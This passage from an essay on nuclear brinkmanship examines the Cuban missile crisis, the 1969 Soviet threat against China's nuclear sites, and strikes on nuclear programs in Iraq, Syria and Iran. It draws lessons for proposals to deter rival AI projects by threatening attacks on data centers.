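American planners assumed that the big missiles in Cuba had warheads, but they did not know about the smaller nuclear weapons meant to repel an invasion. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute at George Washington University, used Soviet military records to count 98 of these weapons. Eighty were for cruise missiles with a range of about 110 miles, twelve were for short-range Luna rockets, and six were bombs for aircraft. American analysts photographed the Lunas on October 25 but discounted the possibility that they had nuclear warheads. They mistook the cruise missiles for conventional coastal defenses.

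As far as the Archive's researchers can tell, Soviet officers in Cuba could not fire the big missiles without codes from Moscow. They could fire the smaller weapons, but historians still argue about whether they had permission. A draft order of September 8 would have let commanders use the weapons against an American attack if they lost contact with Moscow, but Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the operation's planners, said in 1992 that Malinovsky had given the same permission orally. On October 27 Malinovsky sent a cable that forbade any use without an order from Moscow.

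The cable shows that Moscow feared unauthorized use of nuclear weapons and tried to prevent it. But Moscow left the weapons with officers who could have ignored the cable, and who might have lost contact with Moscow soon after an American invasion began. The documents do not fully support the conclusion of the Archive's researchers that Soviet troops would almost certainly have fired nuclear weapons in their first salvo against a landing.

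### The U-2 over Cuba

Major Rudolf Anderson flew over Cuba on the morning of October 27. Soviet generals there had switched on their air defense radars the night before, after Fidel Castro persuaded them that an American attack was coming. According to the National Security Archive (2008), which drew on research by the journalist Michael Dobbs, the generals feared that Anderson had photographed nuclear cruise missiles at a forward position 15 miles from the American naval base at Guantanamo.

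General Stepan Grechko, who ran the air defenses, tried several times to reach his commander, General Issa Pliyev. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Pliyev, who had kidney disease, had gone to rest after a sleepless night. Pliyev had repeatedly asked Moscow for permission to shoot down spy planes but received no answer. Grechko's colleague Leonid Garbuz recalled that they could not reach Moscow in time either. Grechko then said, "Well, let's take responsibility ourselves." Two missiles destroyed the plane and killed Anderson.

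Malinovsky (1962) described the event in a *Note* to Khrushchev dated 10:45 the next morning, more than sixteen hours later. He wrote that the missiles had kept the Americans from getting their photographs, but did not mention that two generals had acted on their own.

Communications failed when they were needed, and subordinates made decisions about using force that belonged to their superiors. The shot was not nuclear, and whether it led to nuclear use depended on how Washington responded. Kennedy's military advisers wanted him to return fire. If he had bombed the air defense sites and then invaded, American troops would have faced the 98 warheads.

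### The U-2 over Soviet territory

Captain Charles Maultsby took off from Alaska at 4 a.m. Washington time on October 27 to collect air samples near the North Pole as part of a routine program for monitoring Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights kept him from navigating by the stars, and he flew into Soviet airspace over the Chukotka Peninsula. Soviet fighters took off from two bases to intercept him but could not bring him down. The Alaskan air defense command sent two F-102 fighters to meet him. According to ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war*, crews had replaced the fighters' conventional weapons with nuclear air-to-air missiles earlier that week because of the alert.

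American eavesdroppers could follow both Maultsby and his pursuers by listening to Soviet air defense communications. But the National Security Archive (2008) established from Pentagon and White House records that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara did not learn of the flight until 1:41 p.m., more than an hour and a half after Maultsby crossed the border. McNamara told Kennedy four minutes later. Maultsby ran out of fuel, glided for most of an hour and landed safely in Alaska at 2:25 p.m.

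The danger here came from contact between forces on alert. If the F-102s had met the Soviet fighters, the American pilots would have had nuclear weapons to defend themselves with. The flight could also have looked like the beginning of an attack. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that his forces could easily have taken the plane "for a nuclear bomber, which might push us to a fateful step." No evidence shows that Soviet commanders made that mistake.

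### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines had sailed for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2012) reports that their captains had oral instructions to use it if an American attack put a hole in the hull. The US Navy did not know about the torpedoes when it dropped small explosive charges to signal submarines to surface. Washington had sent the signaling procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the captains later said it never reached them.

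American deck logs confirm that destroyers tracked the Soviet submarine B-59 and signaled it with practice depth charges, and that it surfaced on the evening of October 27. The rest of the story depends on recollections. The former submariner Ryurik Ketov told the researcher Svetlana Savranskaya in 2012 that B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower and found searchlights, low-flying aircraft and gunfire around him. By his account, Savitsky thought war had started, ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signaling officer was blocking the narrow stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signaling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. According to the National Security Archive (2022), Savitsky's order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

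Vadim Orlov, who led B-59's radio intercept team, gave the journalist Alexander Mozgovoi a different account. In Mozgovoi (2002), *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*, Orlov says Savitsky's outburst came before the submarine surfaced. Savitsky shouted that they would blast the Americans and die, then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, and decided to surface.

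Neither witness saw an exchange on the tower. Ketov commanded another of the four submarines and was not aboard. Arkhipov spoke publicly about that night only once, in 1997. He described the lights and gunfire and suggested that a captain might have dived and assumed that war had begun, but he said nothing about a nuclear torpedo or his own part. The draft report that the submarine commanders prepared for Moscow in December 1962 leaves out the incident.

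This is thin support for the version that became famous in 2002, when the Archive's director said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world" and the Lawrence Journal-World reported that Arkhipov alone had stopped an attack. The evidence makes it likely that a frightened captain spoke of using the torpedo, but it does not show that the crew was about to fire. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes more broadly, without relying on that one night, that bad communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet captains to consider using nuclear weapons more than once.

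All three links were present on the submarine B-59. Its captain had instructions he could carry out alone, he could not ask Moscow whether war had begun, and the ships around him were treating his submarine as a target.

### What a strike on a data center would supply

Delegated nuclear authority is the link hardest to find in an attack on a data center. Soviet officers in Cuba had nuclear weapons because Moscow expected them to fight an invasion, and the submarine captains had nuclear torpedoes because they might meet the US Navy. Destroying a data center gives no officer a nuclear weapon or permission to use one. Air defense crews might fire at the incoming aircraft, as Grechko's did, but their government would probably want them to.

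After a strike, the victim's leaders could still reach their commanders, though communications might fail if the armed forces depended on the same site or its cables. The leaders might not know what was coming next, but they could ask their own officers what was happening, which Savitsky could not do.

The United States also flew over Cuba and hunted submarines around it day after day, which kept forces on alert in contact and gave each side many chances to make a mistake. A single strike doesn't involve such sustained contact, since a missile is in contact with the enemy for minutes and sabotage doesn't require a large military force. Aircraft sent to bomb a data center, or to photograph the damage afterward, would create some contact. The victim might then put its forces on alert, and the attacker might do the same.

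A strike would therefore supply none of the links by itself, unless the target shared its networks with the military, but it could lead the two governments to supply them over the following days. Timing would matter a great deal, because Maultsby's flight was a routine scientific mission that became dangerous only when both countries were ready for war. A raid on a data center during a blockade of Taiwan, for example, would come when the two sides' forces were already watching each other for signs of attack.

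The closest parallel to such a raid is the bombing of the Cuban missile sites, which Kennedy decided against. Norris recounts that the former secretary of state Dean Acheson, who favored the bombing, predicted that the Soviets would destroy American missiles in Turkey and that the United States would then have to destroy a missile base inside the Soviet Union. Asked what came next, Acheson said he hoped that "cooler heads will prevail". Each step in his forecast is a government's deliberate choice, which fits Powell's punishment model better than Schelling's slope, but Acheson could not say where the choices would end. The targets in his example were nuclear missiles, and alliance commitments required the replies. A strike on a data center would put less pressure on the victim to reply in this way.

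### Whether fear of losing control made Khrushchev yield

Historians disagree about how great the danger was. The American Scholar contrasts Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly* with a book by Theodore Voorhees, who argues there was never much danger of nuclear war. Kennedy put the odds "between one out of three and even", as the Belfer Center notes, but his figure is a guess that nobody can check. Kennedy and Khrushchev both believed they might lose control, which is what matters for brinkmanship.

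On the evening of October 27, Robert Kennedy used the risk of uncontrolled escalation as an argument with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, which the National Security Archive published in translation, records him saying that if American planes fired back over Cuba, "a chain reaction will quickly start that will be very hard to stop." Kennedy also mentioned generals who were "itching for a fight" and asked for an answer the next day. His warning closely resembles Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance." Khrushchev's memoirs give a stronger version, in which Kennedy says that the army might overthrow the president. Dobrynin's cable contains no such statement, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk said that Khrushchev had misunderstood or misused the remark.

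The next day, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. He had written to Kennedy on October 26 that if war broke out "it would not be in our power to contain or stop it". The letter supports Schelling's reading, but the same fear affected Kennedy, who made a concession of his own.

The United States had Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey, within range of the Soviet Union. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the president would remove them within four or five months if Moscow kept the promise secret. In *Thirteen Days*, his posthumous memoir, he appears to refuse any exchange. Theodore Sorensen, who edited the book, admitted in 1989 that the diary behind it had been "very explicit" about the deal and that he had cut the passage. The president also deceived his predecessors, telling Harry Truman "We rejected that," according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*.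 When Schelling published *Arms and Influence* in 1966, the public knew that the Soviets had retreated but did not know about the concession Kennedy had made in return.

Nobody knows for certain how much the Jupiters mattered to Khrushchev. In *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali argue from Soviet records that Khrushchev had decided to withdraw before Dobrynin's report reached him. If so, the offer may have made the retreat easier to defend without causing it. The offer still shows that Kennedy preferred making a concession to letting the risk keep rising.

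Khrushchev also had a simpler reason to remove the missiles, because if he refused he would probably lose them anyway, along with Castro's government. In the terms used for attacks on AI projects, this was coercion by denial. More than 100,000 American troops were preparing to invade Cuba, HistoryNet reports. Khrushchev had about 43,000 troops there, and the American navy controlled the sea between them and the Soviet Union.

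Denial and shared risk are hard to separate here, because an invasion of Cuba was also the most likely route to nuclear use. Since Khrushchev knew about the 98 warheads and Kennedy did not, a threat to invade must have looked more dangerous in Moscow than in Washington. The hidden weapons gave Khrushchev a reason to yield but did not restrain Kennedy. B-59 could not have put pressure on either leader, because the Americans did not know about its torpedo and the submariners kept quiet. Both leaders learned of the two U-2 incidents within a day, so those could have put pressure on them.

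Fear of losing control probably pushed Kennedy and Khrushchev toward a settlement and hurried it. But the crisis does not show that this fear would have been enough to produce a settlement if Kennedy had been unable to take Cuba or had offered no concessions.

### What the statistical studies find

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig examined crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001. His data contain 52 observations, each recording how one state fared against one opponent. States with larger nuclear arsenals than their opponents were more likely to achieve their basic goals. Kroenig accepts Schelling's idea that such crises are contests of risk-taking. He adds that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can take more risk.

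Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, by contrast, found in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) that nuclear-armed states did not succeed more often than others when they made coercive threats. Their dataset covers 210 threats, made between 1918 and 2001, in which a state demanded that another change its behavior or face military force. They argue that nuclear weapons help a state defend what it has but are poor tools for taking things from others, because the consequences for the user would be too severe unless its survival were at stake.

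Kroenig reaches a different conclusion from Sechser and Fuhrmann largely because he asks a different question. He compares nuclear states with one another and counts a state as winning if it kept what it already had. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare nuclear states with non-nuclear ones and count a threat as successful only if the target gave in. A nuclear power that kept what it had in a crisis could therefore support Kroenig's finding without counting as a success for Sechser and Fuhrmann.

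Kroenig's sample is also small, and it counts the same confrontation once for each side. It codes Cuba as a victory for the United States, which had about 17 times as many strategic weapons as the Soviet Union, but this leaves out the Jupiter missiles and the army waiting in Florida. Neither study measures how likely a crisis was to get out of control. Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding is more relevant, and discouraging, for a government that wants a rival to abandon an AI project already under way.

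### The four tests applied to October 1962

Kennedy had six days to think before he announced the quarantine, and Khrushchev had most of another week to look for a way out. Their subordinates had far less time to decide. Anderson was over Cuba for 81 minutes, and Grechko decided to fire near the end of that time. If Ketov's account is right, Savitsky gave his order within moments of reaching the tower.

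The United States began with a blockade, which does less harm than a bombing raid, but its next steps might have been far less limited. Kennedy had announced that he would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba with a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union, and his commanders had plans ready to invade Cuba.

The Cuban missile crisis directly involved nuclear forces. The dispute was about nuclear missiles, and the submarines and fighters in the incidents also carried nuclear weapons. Norris thinks, however, that the two countries' forces were less tightly linked than they became later in the Cold War, when an alert on one side might have set off a series of alerts on the other.

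Leaders lost control of particular events but not of the whole crisis. McNamara called back another U-2 that was following Maultsby toward the Pole, Malinovsky sent his cable about the warheads, and Khrushchev ended the confrontation the next day. Their control was still incomplete in mid-November, when Castro ordered Cuban gunners to fire at low-flying American planes while all 98 warheads remained on the island.

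## The Soviet threat to strike China's nuclear sites in 1969

In the summer of 1969, Soviet officials asked foreign governments and Communist parties how they would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. China had carried out its first nuclear test five years earlier and had only a handful of weapons. The crisis is the closest Cold War parallel to the situation MAIM envisages, in which one nuclear power threatens another's strategic program. American officials had considered a similar attack before China's first test, and several of their reasons for dropping the idea also apply to AI projects.

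### Why Washington left China's program alone

President Kennedy dreaded a Chinese bomb. According to William Foster, his arms control director, he wondered aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" might destroy China's nuclear facilities. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that Kennedy's administration also planned seriously. In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed options ranging from propaganda to a tactical nuclear weapon. That September, CIA officials discussed flying in commandos from Taiwan. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach a site as distant as Baotou before Chinese defenders shot down their planes.

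The Joint Chiefs thought Soviet help might decide whether China escalated or quickly gave in. Washington approached Moscow several times without success. Khrushchev told an American envoy in July 1963 that having nuclear weapons would make China "more restrained".

The most thorough objections came from Robert Johnson, a State Department planner. In April 1964 he finished a secret study of four methods, which were American bombing, bombing by Taiwan, attacks by agents already in China, and sabotage teams airdropped by Taiwan. He warned that the United States might not know where all the targets were. Destroying the known ones might gain four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Bombing the sites would take large raids deep inside China, which Beijing or Moscow could mistake for the start of a major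 attack on the mainland, even if the raids came during a limited war elsewhere in Asia.

Johnson had already concluded that the attack would achieve little, because a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia. His worry about missing targets was justified. The CIA expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, and in August 1964 it judged that China did not have enough material for an early test, but a plant at Lanzhou had been producing highly enriched uranium since January.

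On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson, who was campaigning for election on a peace platform, accepted his advisers' view that letting China test was better than attacking without provocation. China tested its bomb a month later. In the terms of the earlier worked example, officials had come to expect a smaller loss from the rival's success and a smaller benefit from attacking, so even a modest risk of war seemed too high. Supporters of MAIM would reply that superintelligence would change the balance of power far more than China's first bombs did, but the attacker would still have to find every target and would only delay the rival.

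### From a border ambush to a nuclear alert

*The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010), written for the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organization, is the most detailed account of the 1969 crisis used here. It draws on memoirs, published documents and work by Chinese and Russian scholars. The central archives in both countries are still hard to access, so some of the most striking details rest on individual recollections, such as those of a secretary to China's defense minister, Lin Biao.

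By 1969 China and the Soviet Union had quarreled for a decade over ideology and their border. On the night of March 1, about 300 Chinese soldiers hid on Zhenbao, a small uninhabited island in the frozen Ussuri River that both countries claimed. The next morning they ambushed a Soviet border patrol, and 31 Soviet guards died in the fighting. Mao Zedong apparently wanted to discourage Soviet pressure with one sharp attack. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia the year before had made him fear that China might be next.

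Soviet leaders saw the ambush as aggression by an unpredictable neighbor. On March 15 their troops probably started a second battle on the island, which lasted nine hours and involved at least 50 Soviet tanks and armored carriers. Moscow then put its nuclear rocket forces in the Far East on alert for several days.

For the next five months the Soviet government alternated between threats and offers of talks. Its radio stations described Soviet nuclear rockets to Chinese listeners in Mandarin, and officials then denied threatening anyone. When Premier Alexei Kosygin tried to telephone Mao on March 21, the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to put him through. In June, Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practiced attacks on Chinese nuclear facilities.

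On August 13 Soviet troops ambushed and killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang, a western region where China had nuclear facilities. Five days later Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. On August 27 CIA director Richard Helms told reporters that Moscow had been asking Communist governments in Eastern Europe about such an attack. The same day, China's leaders set up a group under Premier Zhou Enlai to prepare to evacuate the cities, and the next day they ordered the border provinces to mobilize.

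In early September Kosygin proposed a meeting through Vietnamese officials. Mao hesitated for several days before agreeing, and Zhou received Kosygin at Beijing airport on September 11. Zhou asked about the rumored strike and warned that if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear bases, China would consider itself at war and fight to the end. By the end of the month the two premiers had agreed by letter to hold formal talks in Beijing, and Zhou suggested October 20.

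Chinese fears then grew. Lin, also Mao's designated successor, expected an attack on October 1, China's National Day. He had troops put obstacles on runways around Beijing and proposed emptying a reservoir in case the Soviets blew up its dam. Zhou stopped him because the water would have flooded dozens of communities. When the holiday passed without an attack, Chinese leaders decided the attack would come with the Soviet negotiators, whose plane they suspected of carrying nuclear weapons. Mao left for Wuhan and Lin for Suzhou.

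On October 18, without Mao's prior approval, Lin ordered the armed forces to disperse their heavy weapons and ordered the missile force to prepare for launch. Gerson describes this as the only time China has put its nuclear forces on full alert. The plane landed without incident, and talks opened on October 20.

### What the threat obtained

Gerson calls the outcome a rare success for nuclear compellence. In his account, China dismissed Soviet proposals until it believed the nuclear threats, then agreed to meet. The timing supports him, but he also reports evidence that weakens the claim. Mao had told Zhou to prepare for negotiations as early as March 22. In May, China agreed to discuss navigation on the border rivers. It also offered border talks if Moscow would first admit that the old border treaties were unequal, which Moscow was certain to refuse. The threat therefore seems to have hurried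 Chinese leaders into a step they had already considered. The Hoover Institution emphasizes the death of the Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh more, because it gave the two sides an opening, and concludes that neither gained anything meaningful.

Moscow had asked only for talks about the border. China kept its nuclear program and tested two more devices in late September, one of them thermonuclear. A government that wanted a rival to abandon an AI project would need a much larger concession than the Soviet Union obtained.

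China's preparations suggest that its leaders feared a large, deliberate attack on the country and its leadership more than they feared losing the nuclear program or being drawn into a war that nobody could stop. They had citizens dig air-raid shelters, moved archives out of ministries, increased production of anti-tank weapons, and sent elite units north. They also worried about the nuclear sites, and India's foreign ministry reported that China was moving some of its nuclear facilities to Tibet, but most of the preparations had little to do with saving the program.

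Some outsiders did worry that the fighting could get out of control. According to a document published by the National Security Archive, John Holdridge, a State Department official, warned a Soviet diplomat that it could escalate if "some junior lieutenant" made a wrong decision. This is the kind of risk Schelling described. But the Chinese statements and decisions that Gerson describes show fear of a surprise attack planned in Moscow. The evacuation and the missile alert also came a month after Mao had agreed to the airport meeting, so the danger they created can't explain why he agreed.

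Shared risk may have restrained Moscow more than Beijing. Zhou's threat of endless conventional war was believable because China had huge numbers of soldiers near Soviet cities and the Trans-Siberian Railroad. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet official who later defected, recalled that the Politburo was terrified of a mass Chinese invasion. By his account, Defense Minister Andrei Grechko wanted to use multi-megaton weapons against China, while the senior officer Nikolai Ogarkov warned that even a limited nuclear strike would not stop China from fighting. Gerson found no evidence that Soviet leaders seriously considered a nuclear attack, though there is some evidence that they considered a conventional one. Moscow may therefore never have planned the attack that Zhou's warning was meant to deter.

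### Disbelief, then panic

In March, Chinese leaders had reasons to think that Moscow was bluffing. Soviet officials disowned the threats, which came from newspapers and radio stations. The second battle on Zhenbao looked like retaliation for the first, and the Soviet Union kept offering to talk. Zhou wrote to Mao in early April that the Soviets were putting on "an empty show of strength". The leaders were also busy with a party congress, where tension with Moscow helped them rally support. Gerson presents these explanations as plausible but notes that they cannot yet be confirmed from the archives.

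The August ambush was harder to dismiss, because Chinese leaders could not explain it as retaliation. Gerson thinks Moscow's soundings abroad about an attack mattered even more. A government that hears its rival has discussed an attack with outsiders will probably assume the rival is committed to it. That was probably wrong in 1969, since Moscow seems to have raised the idea mainly to frighten Beijing.

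American officials disagreed about how seriously to take Davydov's question. Secretary of State William Rogers thought Davydov was probably just curious, and his department put the chance of a Soviet strike at "substantially less than fifty-fifty". Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, doubted that the Soviets would ask such a question lightly. Chinese leaders had far more to lose than the Americans did if the Soviets struck.

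Once Mao and Lin believed the threat, they interpreted other events as confirmation. Kosygin had said that the Soviet Union did not want war, but he had not specifically ruled out a nuclear strike. No senior officials had met him at the airport when he returned home, which suggested to Mao and Lin that he did not speak for his government. On September 16 Victor Louis, a Soviet writer with close KGB connections, wrote in a London newspaper that the world would learn of any attack on China's test site only afterward. Chinese leaders recalled that a Japanese envoy had been meeting President Roosevelt before the attack on Pearl Harbor. When October 1 passed without an attack, they took this as a sign that one must be coming.

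The Soviet threat failed to convince China's leaders that yielding would end the danger. They became more frightened after they agreed to talk, because they thought the negotiations were a cover for an attack and expected it to come when the Soviet delegation arrived.

### What carries over to AI projects

Any government that threatened a rival's AI project would have similar trouble making itself understood. In 1969 the Soviet Union followed something like MAIM's escalation ladder, moving from broadcasts to bomber exercises to asking foreign governments about a possible strike. Chinese leaders ignored the milder steps and then prepared for a nuclear attack on Beijing. Clearer threats might have prevented some of this, but Moscow had kept them vague so that it could deny them. A government that discussed bombing data centers with its allies would also risk being misunderstood if the discussion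 leaked.

The crisis also shows how a weaker nuclear power may behave when it doubts its deterrent. The CIA estimated that China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a few bombers, all vulnerable to a first strike. China's leaders relied on manpower to deter the Soviet Union, but they still prepared the missiles for launch when they expected an attack. China's arsenal is far larger today, so its leaders would have less reason to fear losing it in a single raid.

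Two features of 1969 would be missing from most attacks on AI data centers. The first is the long land border. China had about 59 divisions near the border, facing better-equipped Soviet forces, and the two armies had been killing each other's soldiers since March. A strike on the nuclear sites could easily have looked like the start of an invasion. The United States and China share no border, so neither could follow an attack on a data center by marching an army into the other's territory.

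The threatened sites were also part of China's nuclear forces or produced the material for them. An attack might have left China unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so its leaders had a reason to ready their missiles before losing them. Losing a data center would rarely give a government that reason. The alerts and nuclear threats of 1969 fit the strategic-asset hypothesis, but they are weak evidence for it in the case of AI, because fear for the country's territory, leaders and nuclear weapons is enough to explain them, regardless of how much China valued the program itself.

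### The four tests applied to 1969

The crisis moved more slowly than the Cuban missile crisis. Almost eight months passed between the first ambush and the start of talks, and Chinese leaders had two weeks after Helms's announcement to decide whether to meet Kosygin. They created much of the later urgency themselves by predicting attacks on particular days. As the Soviet delegation's plane approached, Lin demanded minute-by-minute updates and refused to sleep until it had landed.

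The fighting stayed small and near the border, partly because Mao told his commanders after March 15 to stop. The threatened strike was much less likely to stay limited. The Soviets hinted at a surgical attack on nuclear facilities, but Zhou said China would treat it as the start of a war, and Chinese leaders prepared for attacks on their cities.

Both countries put nuclear forces on alert, though seven months apart, and the proposed targets were nuclear sites. Gerson warns that Moscow could have detected China's October alert, mistaken it for preparations to launch, and struck first. He gives no evidence that Soviet commanders came close to doing so.

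Leaders kept control of most of the fighting, though sources disagree about whether Moscow or a local commander decided to use a new rocket launcher on March 15. The more serious failure came in October, when China's frightened top leaders made hurried decisions on little reliable evidence. Lin sent the alert order on his own initiative, and it included a type of missile that was not yet operational, but he insisted that only Mao could approve a launch.

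## Bombing and sabotage of nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran

Israel and the United States have attacked nuclear programs in Iraq, Syria and Iran, whereas the Soviet Union only threatened China's nuclear sites. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program. The attacks on these three countries are good evidence on whether a government can destroy part of a rival's prized program without starting a war, but much weaker evidence about the risk of nuclear escalation, because none of them had nuclear weapons.

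### Osirak and what Iraq did next

On June 7, 1981, Israeli warplanes destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that France had almost finished building for Iraq. They hit one site and left within minutes, and Israel announced the raid. Iraq did not strike back. It had been at war with Iran since the previous September, and it has no border with Israel. *The Begin Doctrine*, a paper from the Israeli security institute INSS, lists all-out war among the risks of such raids, particularly where the two countries share a border.

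Iraq responded to the raid by starting a secret weapons program. In *Revisiting Osirak*, the political scientist Malfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to show that no such program had existed before. Without the reactor, Iraq had to take a harder and slower technical route. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money, and by 1987 Iraq had begun work on weaponization. Braut-Hegghammer describes the program as grossly inefficient, yet a decade after the raid Iraq was close to being able to build nuclear weapons. It then lost the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition bombed its nuclear sites.

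Israel's raid on Osirak worked as denial, at least for a time, but it failed as coercion, since it clearly did not persuade Saddam to give up seeking a bomb. Israel's defenders can argue that Iraq had no bomb in 1991 because the raid pushed it onto a slower route. Nobody can check this, partly because historians disagree about how useful Osirak would have been for making weapons.

The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that bombing can drive a nuclear program underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security. The owner of a bombed data center might likewise spread its work over smaller or better hidden sites, which would probably slow the project but also make it harder for the attacker to watch.

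### Al-Kibar and the uses of silence

On September 6, 2007, seven Israeli warplanes destroyed a building near al-Kibar in eastern Syria. As Spector and Cohen recount in *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor*, the CIA later identified it as a nearly completed reactor, built with North Korean help. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)* puts the reactor's alleged capacity at enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. The CIA had only "low confidence" that Syria was pursuing a weapons program, because it had found none of the other plants such a program would need.

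Israel did not publicly admit its 2007 raid on Syria until 2018. According to DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007*, documents Israel released then show that officials kept quiet because they feared Syria would retaliate and cause a war. According to Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, the security agencies all favored a "low-signature" operation so that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could plausibly deny what had happened.

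Assad used the opportunity, though clumsily. His government first claimed that Israeli planes had entered Syrian airspace and been driven away. He then said the planes had hit a deserted military camp, and later that he reserved the right to retaliate, though not necessarily "bomb for bomb". Ten years later, Syria had not responded.

Israel's silence about the raid let Assad avoid choosing between fighting a stronger enemy and looking weak. He also had his own reason to keep quiet, since any demand for revenge would have raised the question of what the building was for.

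Assad knew Israel had bombed Syria, so Israel could in principle have frightened him privately without embarrassing him in public. But Israel kept silent to make retaliation less likely, which also reduced any danger of war that might have put pressure on him.

An attacker would have trouble repeating this with a commercial data center, because customers would lose service, neighbors would film the fire, and the owner would have no secret facility to hide. A secret government AI project would be a closer match.

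### Stuxnet at Natanz

The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, interfered with the equipment that controlled centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges there in late 2009 or early 2010. The centrifuges often broke anyway, but the losses were higher than expected, and the paper suggests that Stuxnet could explain them. Iran had about 9,000 centrifuges at the plant, according to the newspaper Dawn.

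In a follow-up that the Iran Times quotes, the same researchers concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium. They added that the centrifuge losses might matter more than they seemed to, because Iran perhaps had enough material for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in total and had already lost about 1,000 to ordinary breakdowns.

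Stuxnet's secrecy kept the danger of escalation low because there was no visible attack for Iran to answer. Centrifuges already failed often at the plant, no one died, and no government claimed responsibility. Outside experts identified the worm only months after the damage. War on the Rocks, an online security journal, notes that Stuxnet did not lead to an especially menacing crisis, much less a war. It also describes cyber operations as a substitute for force in later crises. In June 2019, President Trump called off airstrikes on Iran at the last minute because he feared that deaths would lead to escalation, and he allowed a nonlethal operation instead.

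Stuxnet could not coerce Iran while it remained secret, because managers who think their machines are wearing out have no reason to offer an enemy concessions. The worm's exposure rattled the Iranians, according to Albright and his colleagues. But it gave them reason to fear more sabotage rather than a war that nobody could stop.

### June 2025, from the first raid to the ceasefire

On June 13, 2025, Israel attacked nuclear sites, air defenses and missile bases across Iran and killed senior officials and nuclear scientists. The attack was much broader than the raids on Osirak and al-Kibar. Iran fired 150 missiles at Israel in response, according to the US Congressional Research Service briefing *Israeli Attack on Iran* (2025).

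The United States joined in on the evening of June 21, striking three nuclear facilities from the air and sea. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strikes on Nuclear Sites in Iran* (2025) quotes American officials who called the operation "very narrowly tailored" and said it was not about regime change. They wanted to wreck the nuclear program and compel Iran to negotiate a settlement.

Two days later Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East. *What to Know About Iran's Attack on US Facilities in Qatar* (Thornebrooke, 2025) reports that Iran said it had matched the number of bombs the Americans dropped. Iran had also warned Washington in advance. The attack caused no casualties, and the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report* (2025) that evening called it "largely symbolic". CNN reported that Trump thanked Iran for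 its "early notice" and encouraged Israel to stop its own attacks.

Within hours, Trump announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran, which Qatar had helped to mediate. It nearly collapsed at once. Israel's defense minister, Israel Katz, accused Iran of firing more missiles and ordered "high-intensity strikes" on Tehran, according to Fox News (2025). But the two countries did not return to open war for eight months.

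Iran's attack on Al Udeid closely fits Powell's punishment model. The Iranian government chose the target, the number of missiles and the time, and told its enemy beforehand to prevent misunderstanding. This was a clearer signal than any Moscow or Beijing sent in 1969. Iran also had good reason to be careful, because Israel had damaged its air defenses and the United States could have done far more harm.

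The strikes set the nuclear program back but did not produce the settlement that American officials wanted. Official American accounts differ on how far the program was set back. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026) notes that one official strategy document describes the program as "significantly degraded" and another as "obliterated". International inspectors left Iran that June and have not been able to examine the bombed sites since. In November 2025 an Iranian deputy foreign minister said the country was not enriching uranium, but American intelligence reported that Iran intended to rebuild.

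The loss of inspectors points to a problem for MAIM, whose supporters want to use inspections to identify dangerous AI projects. A government that has just been bombed is unlikely to admit foreign inspectors who could help choose the next targets.

### How the wider war began

The next war followed a two-month American military buildup rather than an incident. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026), the buildup started in late December 2025. In January, unrest broke out in Iran, and Trump reportedly considered intervening to support the protesters. American and Iranian officials were also negotiating over the nuclear program, and on February 26 both sides reported "significant" progress, according to a timeline in The War Horse, a military news site.

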